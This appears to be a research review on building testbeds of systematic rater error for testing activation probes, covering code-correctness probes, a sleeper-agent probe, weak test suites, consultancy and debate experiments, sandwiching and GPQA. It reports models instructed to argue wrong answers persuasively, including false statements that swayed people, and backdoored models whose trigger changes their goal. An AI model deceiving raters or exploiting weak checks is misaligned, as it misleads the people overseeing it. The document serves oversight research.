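One possibility is that the model had no internal record that its programs were wrong, as may happen when a faulty program is a failed attempt at a correct one. The model's outward confidence would be little evidence either way. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that several coding models gave nearly the same probability to the words of failing programs as to those of passing ones.

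Some evidence suggests that models of this size can recognise correct code. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With the best settings on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use existing software libraries, a probe picked the correct one of four candidate programs 71–77% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But each pair of programs used to fit the probe consisted of the benchmark's own solution and a model's failed attempt, so the probe may have learned to recognise differences in style as well as correctness.

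*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) avoided that problem by probing a 4-billion-parameter model before it had written anything. The probe's AUROC for predicting whether the model's program would pass its tests was 0.88, or 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length. This suggests that the model has some information about which problems it will fail, but does not show that it can find a bug, because a score computed from the problem alone is the same for every program written to solve it.

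Another possible reason is that Wen and colleagues used the wrong probe. The probe's two training texts contain no code, and they contrast an AI that calls itself helpful with one that denies it. In a sleeper agent, the trigger changes what the model is trying to do, and a probe might detect that change without detecting any bug. A model that writes a bug by mistake may show no such change.

Finally, models may represent natural errors differently from planted ones. Ribeiro and colleagues made small changes to correct programs, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and fitted probes to the difference between the correct and altered versions. On BigCodeBench, these probes were right 83.3% of the time on new altered programs. But when picking a correct program from candidates that included models' own failed attempts, they were right only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.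 Probes fitted to the benchmark's ordinary programs averaged 56.7% on the same task. About a third of the gap between the two kinds of probe came from choosing a layer that suited altered programs but not natural ones. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the gap was only about five points (47.6% against 52.8%), so probes fitted to planted bugs don't always do much worse.

### A measurement that would separate the explanations

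The missing measurement is a probe fitted to the test suite's verdicts on the trained model's own programs. The experimenter would collect several programs for each problem, keep the problems with at least one pass and one failure, and fit the probe on some problems and test it on others. Comparing programs written by the same model for the same problem means that neither the problem's difficulty nor the author's style can give away the answer. The experimenter would also fit a second probe to programs with planted bugs. The explanations predict different results:

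| Explanation | Probe fitted to natural errors, tested on natural errors | Probe fitted to planted bugs, tested on natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the information | near 0.5 | near 0.5 |
| The original probe was unsuitable | high | high |
| The model represents natural errors differently | high | near 0.5 |

The second probe should also score well on new planted bugs, or its failure on natural errors would mean little. The experimenter should report the AUROC separately for programs that raters misjudged, since a probe might detect only the bugs that people catch anyway.

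The same experiment should also record the model's stated answer. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) includes a suitable procedure. The procedure shows a model the same tasks and solutions at several points in training, without test results, and asks whether each solution is correct for every valid input. If the model's answers become less accurate during training while a probe's accuracy stays the same, the model has kept information that it no longer reports.

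### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

When experimenters plant bugs in a program, they know where the bugs are. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs on a large scale and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler.

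Other contractors reviewed the altered programs. They reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They still caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to short reviews, and less to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. A longer time limit therefore does not by itself make raters reliable.

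For comparison, McAleese and colleagues collected natural bugs from programs that a rater had already marked down for a clear fault. These bugs were less severe and easier to catch than the inserted ones. But a bug could enter this set only if a person had noticed it, so the result doesn't show that natural bugs are easy to catch in general. The natural bugs that matter most for a testbed are those that everyone missed, and this method excludes them.

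McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs differed considerably from the errors that models make on their own. They also found that CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A probe fitted to inserted bugs could miss the same kinds of error.

A smaller experiment in the same paper offers a way to collect natural bugs that people miss. McAleese and colleagues sampled a model many times on hard competition problems until they had one program that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to identify the program that passed, without running the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems became harder, and AI critiques did not help significantly. Every bug in this set came from a model, and no rater had to notice a bug for it to be included.

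Their work also shows why a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks information. They trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, then looked at the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critic models still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of those cases. An experimenter whose probe fails should therefore also ask the model to find and explain the bug.

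Simple planted bugs are much less useful with newer models. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models review short programs, and the models accepted only about 1% of the buggy ones. A model's stated answer on such bugs is right almost every time, so an internal signal can add little. A testbed for current models needs longer programs or subtler errors.

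### When the test suite is wrong

Passing a test suite shows only that a program works on those tests. If no input in the suite triggers the bug, a wrong program receives a gold label of "correct". Many test suites are written by people, who may well forget the same inputs that raters forget.

APPS, the source of the problems in Wen and colleagues' experiment, has this weakness. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that of 50 programs that had passed the APPS tests, one per problem, 60% were wrong when checked by hand. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because these programs came from a weak model that had up to 10,000 attempts at each problem, and so many chances to pass by luck. McAleese and colleagues' method of sampling until a program passes carries the same risk.

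An incomplete test suite can make a probe's AUROC look lower than it is. Suppose that 30% of the programs that pass are wrong, and that a perfect probe scores them like any other wrong program. Measured against the test suite, its AUROC would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85. With 60% wrong, it would be 0.70. On these assumptions, a perfect probe would still score above chance. This problem does not undermine the rise in the false positive rate that Wen and colleagues found, because they computed it only on programs that had failed a test.

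Larger programs have the same problem. In SWE-bench, models write patches to fix reported bugs in real software projects, and the projects' own tests decide whether a patch works. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks, in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and rejected 15.7% of passing patches on the 26 Verified tasks whose original tests it had found insufficient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote new tests aimed at plausible but wrong patches, and these rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, or about 20%. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI auditor searched for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the official one, and rejected 26.8% of the patches. The studies examined different patches, but a more thorough search seems to find more errors.

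Some of those rejections may be mistakes, because a patch can differ from the official one and still be valid. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the first version of the SWE-ABS tests demanded details specific to the official patch in 53 of the 500 tasks, and its creators had to revise or remove them. It also describes an OpenAI audit in which experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found some tests that required a particular implementation and others that checked for things the task description never mentioned. A test suite can therefore reject correct programs as well as accept incorrect ones.

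Farrag found that the checking code released with an earlier study of AI reviewers never ran the tests for one of the study's benchmarks, Mostly Basic Programming Problems. Further checks found bugs in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the labels. Under the original scoring, AI reviewers that had to explain and fix each fault appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs. The figure was 5.9% on the audited programs with corrected labels, which suggests that most of the reviewers' apparent errors came from wrong labels.

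Better tests can keep many wrong programs from passing. The AlphaCode researchers made new inputs by altering existing ones, and kept only those on which 30 correct programs gave the same output. They also removed problems that still had too few tests. Together, these steps cut the share of wrong programs among those that passed from 62% to 4% in their dataset. Requiring many correct programs to agree also guards against tests that accept only one way of solving a problem.

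## Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

Raters can check a program by running it, but on many questions people have no similar check and rely on someone who seems to know more than they do. An experimenter can recreate this situation by choosing questions with known answers, withholding the evidence from the rater, and having an adviser argue for an answer that may be wrong.

### Consultancy, debate and open consultancy

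In consultancy, the rater (usually called the judge in this literature) talks to a single adviser. The experimenter randomly assigns the adviser one of two answers to defend, so the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In debate, two advisers defend opposite answers and can attack each other's claims. In open consultancy, a single adviser argues for the answer it believes is correct, so the share of wrong answers depends on how much the adviser knows.

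Researchers proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. They describe it as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, in which the system defends falsehoods on purpose. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. Consultancy is a bad way to supervise AI because its judges have poor accuracy, but this makes it useful in a testbed, where rater errors are needed.

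### Judges who could not read the story

Michael and colleagues took science fiction stories from QuALITY and used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and most hurried readers had not. Judges saw two answers, one right and one tempting but wrong, along with the advisers' arguments and short quotations from the story that the software had verified, but they couldn't read the story itself. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both judges and advisers. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human advisers.

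*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question, but with only language models as advisers. For the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21. They also tried language models as judges.

| Judges and advisers | Debate | Consultancy | No adviser |
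|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people judging people | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues: models judging GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Most mistakes in consultancy came from dishonest consultants. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. If the sessions were evenly split between honest and dishonest consultants, judges must have rejected the right answer in only about 12% of the honest ones. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it.

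GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can tell when an adviser is lying clumsily, but always have some doubt about an honest argument. So telling a model to defend a wrong answer doesn't guarantee that the argument will persuade anyone.

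Khan and colleagues then made the consultants more persuasive, mainly by having them write more versions of each argument to choose from. The judges became less accurate, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. In debate, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same judge raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy, as expected if the errors are systematic. The judges in these comparisons were language models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

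Khan and colleagues did not want to use the answer key to choose their human judges, so they kept people who agreed with the other judges and explained their verdicts well. This matters for a testbed because people selected for agreement may share more mistakes than ordinary raters do.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the comparison to a wider range of tasks, using weak models instead of humans to judge stronger models. Debate again beat consultancy. When the single adviser could choose its own answer, judges did slightly better than with a debate if it chose correctly, but much worse if it chose wrongly.

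### Talking people out of right answers

Newer models are much better at defending wrong answers. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, which people answered correctly about half the time. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth scaled down to the same size. Participants answered all 30 questions, then discussed five of them with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model always defended the right answer for some participants and always defended the wrong one for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

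In one experiment, 128 students received no feedback on their answers, and their fifth conversation with the model was about a question on which they were very unsure. 90% switched to the model's answer when it had been right in the previous four conversations, compared with 89% when it had been wrong in all four. On these questions, the model was no more persuasive when defending the truth than when defending a falsehood.

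A larger experiment with 420 students was a harder test of the model. Each student's last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, 38% gave up their right answer after four conversations with a helpful model and 48% after four with an unhelpful one, a difference that could be due to chance. When students saw the right answer after each conversation, the figures were 67% with the helpful model and 21% with the unhelpful one.

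Other students in the same experiment saw only the AI's answer, with no argument. Without feedback, 16% to 19% of them switched. The conversation therefore caused many errors that deference to the AI's answer alone would not have caused.

An experimenter can influence how often raters err by choosing questions based on how confident raters are in their answers. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to yield to a true answer than to a false one. For people who were 50% confident, the gap was about 1 point.

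Some wrong answers are hard even for a model to defend. GPT-4.5, used in the first three experiments, backed down in 54% of the conversations where it was told to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its ten-day size on day 5. GPT-5 replaced it in the fourth experiment and never backed down in 702 conversations, although Jones and colleagues had removed the questions that caused the most trouble. Participants ended up with GPT-5's assigned answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers.

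Debate seems to protect people less on topics they may already have opinions about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate on disputed factual claims, below the 84% and 88% on science fiction stories. The tasks differ in other ways, so prior opinions may not be the reason. Debate still beat consultancy for every type of judge.

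### Deferring to a model that is usually right

A consultant that is wrong half the time deserves no trust, but people usually have reason to expect a correct answer from an AI system. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation by telling participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and letting it give its own answers.

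In their first study, 192 online workers each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers selected the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants gave an answer with a probability, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. (The methods section gives the model in the conversations as GPT-3.5, but the introduction to the study mentions GPT-4.)

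Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer. Those who had read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved.

In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on questions the model got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, so the arguments may have helped partly by making people warier. A planned test found that the arguments had no significant effect on how well people told the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

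Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. Of those 72, 40 caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both. For another 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly, so these participants never heard a consistent case for the wrong answer. A testbed can avoid this problem by showing every rater the same prewritten argument, or by recording which answer the model supported in each conversation.

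### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues suspected that the first study had given people too little time and no way to check the model's claims. For the second, they hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks and earned $17.50 per question. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a third. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

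The suggested questions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and thought that only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

On average, participants' research did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. After 20 minutes of looking for evidence, they were on average more confident in its answer than before, even when it was wrong. From before they saw the answer to the end of their research, their confidence in it rose less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they did pick up some information.

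The participants' explanations suggest why. The later conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), quotes several people who became surer of a wrong answer because they found nothing that contradicted it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Some of the rise may be reasonable, though, because a person who knows that a model is usually right and finds nothing against its answer in a 20-minute search has some grounds for greater confidence. In either case the rater becomes surer of a wrong label, so more time and internet access do not necessarily remove such errors.

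Ten more people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 and 6 in the two main groups, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but this pattern is what one would expect if most of the 106 followed the same answers. People who defer to a model can be as accurate as people working alone and still make different mistakes, because they tend to err on the questions the model gets wrong rather than where their own research fails.

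### Assigned or freely chosen answers

The experimenter can assign the adviser's answer or let the adviser choose it. Assigning it produces wrong answers faster, especially when the adviser is usually right. Suppose a testbed needs 300 cases in which a rater accepts a wrong answer. If half of the answers are wrong and judges accept 40% of those, as with Michael and colleagues' human consultants, this takes 1,500 judgements. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, a quarter of the model's answers were wrong and people failed to correct 120 of 192, or 62.5%. At those rates, it takes about 1,900 judgements. If the model were right 95% of the time and people failed to correct the same share of its mistakes, it would take 9,600.

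Recchia and colleagues' way of choosing questions is a compromise. The experimenter can have a strong model answer thousands of questions, then build a set in which a quarter of its answers are wrong. The mistakes are the model's own, and the experimenter can truthfully tell raters that the model is usually right. But some of a strong model's apparent mistakes will be errors in the answer key, so the questions it seems to get wrong need the most careful checking.

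The usual objection to assigned answers is that an adviser who is wrong half the time makes raters unnaturally suspicious. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on whether raters see the right answers. The model's record made a large difference when they did, but no clear difference when they didn't. To avoid destroying trust, an experimenter could therefore withhold feedback or mix a few wrong answers with many right ones.

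Another problem is that random assignment can make the rater errors random too. If a coin toss decides which answer the adviser defends, and raters tend to believe what they hear, the toss also determines many of the labels. Two raters who hear opposite cases for the same question will tend to give opposite labels, so pooling their votes will cancel some of the error. If a model is trained on only the questions and labels, these mistakes will act much like random label flips. In open consultancy the errors are more systematic, because the same question tends to lead the same model to the same wrong answer. To get a similar effect with assigned answers, the experimenter can look for questions where the case for the wrong answer is especially convincing, and present that case to every rater.

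### A measure of what training would reward

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to both forms of consultancy as baselines. When the consultant's answer is assigned at random, they argue, debate beating consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses its own answer, so a judge who always believes it will be very accurate as long as the model is honest and capable. This arrangement could score higher on accuracy than careful supervision, even though it involves no supervision.

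They propose to measure how much more an adviser gains by defending the truth than by defending a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer after an adviser has defended it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge assigns to the false answer after an adviser has defended that one. The two come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, and an adviser trained to win approval would do better by telling the truth.

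Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge, using a version of the measure that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored about 1.4, consultancy about 0.3, and the judge with no adviser 1.2, so consultancy rewarded honesty less than leaving the judge alone did. This was a small demonstration with one model as judge, and it does not show how human judges would do.

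Their objection applies to experiments that compare methods of supervision, not to using consultancy to mislead raters. Their measure can help to build a testbed if the experimenter computes it for each question separately. Suppose raters give the true answer a probability of 0.7 after hearing the case for it, while other raters give the false answer 0.8 after hearing the case for that. The difference in log probability is then about −0.13, and training on these ratings would favour the false answer. An internal signal would be most useful on questions with negative scores like this one.

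### What an internal signal's success would show

An adviser assigned a wrong answer often has the information needed to answer correctly, and may defend the wrong answer only because its instructions tell it to. This makes the setup a fair test of whether a probe can recover that information. But a probe on the adviser's activations could succeed by detecting the instruction to mislead, or the resulting lies. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, models made false statements in 94% of conversations when defending a wrong answer and in 7% when defending a right one. A probe that detected deliberate lying would be valuable, but it might not detect honest mistakes.

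The experimenter can remove the instruction to defend an answer by probing a second model that reads the question and the argument without that instruction. The text still contains the false statements, so it also helps to probe this model on the question alone. The experimenter also needs the model's stated answer to check whether simply asking it would have been enough.

Open consultancy is a harder test. When raters defer to the model, most of their wrong answers are also the model's stated answers. A signal from the model that was right on those questions, and stayed accurate on the rest, would provide information that asking the model could not. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that such signals sometimes exist. The experimenter should ask each question several times, because a model that was wrong once may be right on the next attempt. If the signal fails, the experimenter again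 needs a probe fitted to the gold labels as a ceiling.

Debate removes one of the shortcuts. The transcript contains a case for each answer, so the probe has to identify which side is right, not just detect that someone is lying. But people also make fewer mistakes. At the error rates of 16% and 12% in the two human experiments, collecting 300 mistakes would take about 1,900 or 2,500 debates, respectively. Some of those may not be real mistakes. Michael and colleagues found a faulty question or answer key behind 13% of the debates that judges got wrong, compared with 4% of the consultancies they got wrong. These percentages represent only about three cases and one case, but when judges make fewer real mistakes, faulty labels can make up a larger share of the apparent ones.

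## Questions that only experts can check

A rater who doesn't understand the subject can get an answer wrong even with unlimited time and all the evidence. Someone with no medical training can read two descriptions of an operation as often as they like and still not know which one a surgeon would follow. For questions like this, an experimenter can collect the rater labels from non-experts and the gold labels from experts.

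### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to practise supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. Bowman and colleagues, who ran the first experiment based on the idea, explain it with Cotra's example of medical advice. A large language model is trained on far more medical research than any one doctor has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed social media posts, so it may give bad advice even when it has the information to give good advice.

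In a sandwiching experiment, people with no medical training try to get reliable advice from such a model. They can question it, compare its answers or train it further, but they can't consult a doctor or the medical literature. When they are satisfied, doctors judge the advice. If it is bad, the researchers change the method and try again. The researchers want a method that works the first time and without doctors, since no expert could check a system that outperforms all of them.

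In a testbed, non-experts supply the rater's labels, experts supply the gold labels, and the model supplies its stated answers and activations. Cotra wanted to help non-experts reach the truth, but a testbed needs their mistakes, so an experiment in which they still get the answers wrong may make a good testbed. The rule against using experts also applies to fitting the probe, because a probe fitted to expert labels can show that the activations contain the answer, but not that anyone could have extracted it without experts.

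### People, a model, and both together

Bowman and colleagues simplified the proposal. Their participants could only chat with the model, not train it or look inside it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained with RLHF, and on QuALITY it received the whole story.

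The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied ten participants, five for each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help, then a different 100 without it. Seeing the correct answer after each question let them learn what kinds of questioning worked, but this feedback would be impossible in real supervision.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
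| Model, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These figures leave out the most accurate participant in each group. Without help, those two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, well above the model, so the model's accuracy did not fall between theirs and the experts'. Bowman and colleagues concede that excluding them makes it harder to notice cases where the model fails to help.

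MMLU barely met the requirements even then. The model's direct answers were no more accurate than the average participant's, and its best result only equalled the weighted vote of four unaided participants (66%). The expert figure is also only an estimate of how well a committee of specialists might do.

People working with the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided, which was encouraging for supervision. Their remaining mistakes are more interesting for a testbed. The weighted vote of people using the model was wrong on 22 of the 100 MMLU questions, and its combined confidence was at the maximum of 99% on about 16 of those. On QuALITY, it was at the maximum on about 11 of the 14 mistakes. The vote multiplies the participants' probabilities, so four people who each gave the same answer 60% would reach about 99%. The figure therefore reflects agreement more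 than individual certainty, but a testbed of systematic errors needs cases where people agree on a wrong answer.

Bowman and colleagues thought the model probably had further information that conversation did not bring out, and that methods for inspecting its internals might recover some of it. Their experiment did not test this.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Some participants asked the model for facts and definitions before mentioning the question itself, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. Others presented each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions. Bowman and colleagues suggested that such cross-examination contributed to the good results.

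Recchia and colleagues later analysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for MMLU, which is that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Across 399 attempts, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

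A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that participants know some of the answers and guess among four options otherwise. Their unaided score of 57.2% then implies that they know 43%. If they answer those themselves and accept the model's direct answer on the other 57%, their expected accuracy is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76,

which is very close to the 75.4% they achieved. The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on the questions people don't know as on the others. If it is less accurate there, as seems likely, questioning the model must have added something.

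The transcripts don't show that questioning did harm, either. People presumably ask more about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong anyway. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants didn't have time to read the stories, so they had little knowledge of their own to use. The same calculation for QuALITY predicts 72%, somewhat below the actual 76.8%, so cross-examination may have helped more on that task.

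Having people answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest stops working as models improve. Suppose people think they know 43% of the answers and are right about 90% of those. If the model is right 57% of the time, this strategy raises their overall accuracy to 71%, from the 57% they would get by always deferring. If the model is right 95% of the time, it lowers their accuracy from 95% to 93%. In both cases, they pass on the model's mistakes on all the other questions. Recchia and colleagues write in the extended version of their paper that the advantage people get from knowing things the model doesn't "diminishes as models continue to scale in capability".

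Labels produced this way contain both the raters' own false beliefs and the model's mistakes. An experimenter can tell them apart by recording each rater's answer before the rater sees the model's, as Recchia and colleagues did.

### How GPQA was made

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, comes closer to what a testbed needs. It consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback. The writer then revised the question, and a third specialist tried it. Finally, three skilled non-experts attempted it with web access and large bonuses for correct answers, spending more than 35 minutes per question on average.

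*GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page by the independent AI model tester Artificial Analysis, gives an accuracy of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts. The experts' figure rises to 74% if one also counts questions on which an expert later recognised their own mistake.

Researchers mostly use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* explains that experts answered these questions correctly and at most one of the three non-experts did. Artificial Analysis reports 65% accuracy for experts and 34% for non-experts on Diamond, but these figures must come from a larger set of questions, because non-experts can't average above 33.3% if at most one in three answered each Diamond question correctly.

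The gap in accuracy between experts and non-experts makes the non-experts promising as raters. They had plenty of time, web access and a reason to try hard, so haste alone doesn't explain their mistakes. Experts could answer many of the same questions, so the experimenter has gold labels to compare with the non-experts' answers.

But people who score 34% on questions with four options are mostly guessing. If they either know the answer or pick an option at random, they know only 12% of the answers. Choosing the questions that most people got wrong doesn't solve this, as with QuALITY's hard questions, because if all three non-experts guess, there is an 84% chance that at most one will be right.

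The experimenter could mislead these non-experts by showing them a persuasive argument for one of the wrong options. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would work well, because unsure people yielded to false answers almost as readily as to true ones. The experimenter would also need more than three raters per question and should record each rater's confidence. A question belongs in the testbed if most raters choose the same wrong option with some confidence.

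### Solutions with marked errors

A rater can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, and a verdict of "correct" or "flawed" doesn't reveal this. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of worked solutions in which experts have confirmed that a solution is correct or, in most cases, identified what is wrong with it.

| Dataset | Subject | Material | Samples |
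|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | Solutions by models, with the models' own mistakes | 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science | Correct solutions, and flawed ones written by experts | 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics | Correct and flawed solutions by models | 190 |
| Python650 | Coding | Arguments by models for and against a program | 1,296 |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban | Solutions by models, with a verdict on each sentence | 452 |

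Recchia and colleagues tested whether models could tell correct solutions from flawed ones, and whether they could identify the same error as the expert in the flawed ones. Another model judged whether the two errors matched, which may have favoured some ways of describing an error. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones but worse at identifying the error, a difference that scoring only the verdicts would have missed.

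One part of Python650 contains arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its faults or otherwise reason badly. The best model found the problem in only 40% of these arguments, and human experts found it in 26%. The experts often disagreed, so some items may be ambiguous. Still, the result suggests that a correct conclusion makes bad reasoning harder to notice.

Suppose a testbed contains 100 flawed solutions, each with one error in ten steps. A rater who distrusts everything would reject all 100 and get every verdict right. If the same rater then guessed which step was faulty in each solution, they would be right about ten times. So the experimenter should credit a rater with finding an error only if the rater can say where it is.

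Marked errors also help test a probe. A probe that scores whole solutions may only have learned which questions are hard, or which writing style tends to go with mistakes. With the CELS data, an experimenter could instead compute a score after each sentence and check whether it drops at the sentence that experts marked. Neither the question's difficulty nor the author's style would explain such a drop, because all the sentences in a solution share a question and an author.

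Inserted errors are less suitable for this purpose because whoever changed a step may have left traces in its wording. Adversarial MedQA avoids this problem because a model made all of its errors without being asked to. Later steps often depend on an earlier mistake, so it is best to score the probe only on the first error.

Even experts may not agree on where a flawed solution first goes wrong. When Recchia and colleagues gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each GPQA question, it identified the same first error as they had in only 78.5% of cases. The datasets also contain no verdicts from non-experts, so an experimenter would have to collect the rater's labels separately.

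### Models that outscore the experts

Sandwiching needs a model that is better than the raters but worse than the experts, and on many benchmarks the leading models are no longer worse than the experts. Vals AI stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because the scores were so high. In its final ranking, from September 2026, the best model scored 95.45%. Artificial Analysis has since recorded 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

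Models still have some room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by specialists. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a top score of 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5.

High model scores don't affect the answer key, and non-experts still get the questions wrong. But the model's stated answer is now nearly always right, which is also the problem with simple planted bugs. A model that scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond misses about seven questions. That is too few to show that a probe works better than asking the model, and some of the seven may be mistakes in the answer key.

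### Weaker models, handicapped raters and checkable answers

One solution is to probe a weaker model. Llama 3.3 70B scored 50% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's tests, which is clearly better than the non-experts and leaves 99 questions where a probe could improve on the model's answer. Its weights are public, so researchers can read its activations. But the models that score in this range are mostly old, and a probe that works on Llama 3.3 might not work on a newer model. A recent Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9%.

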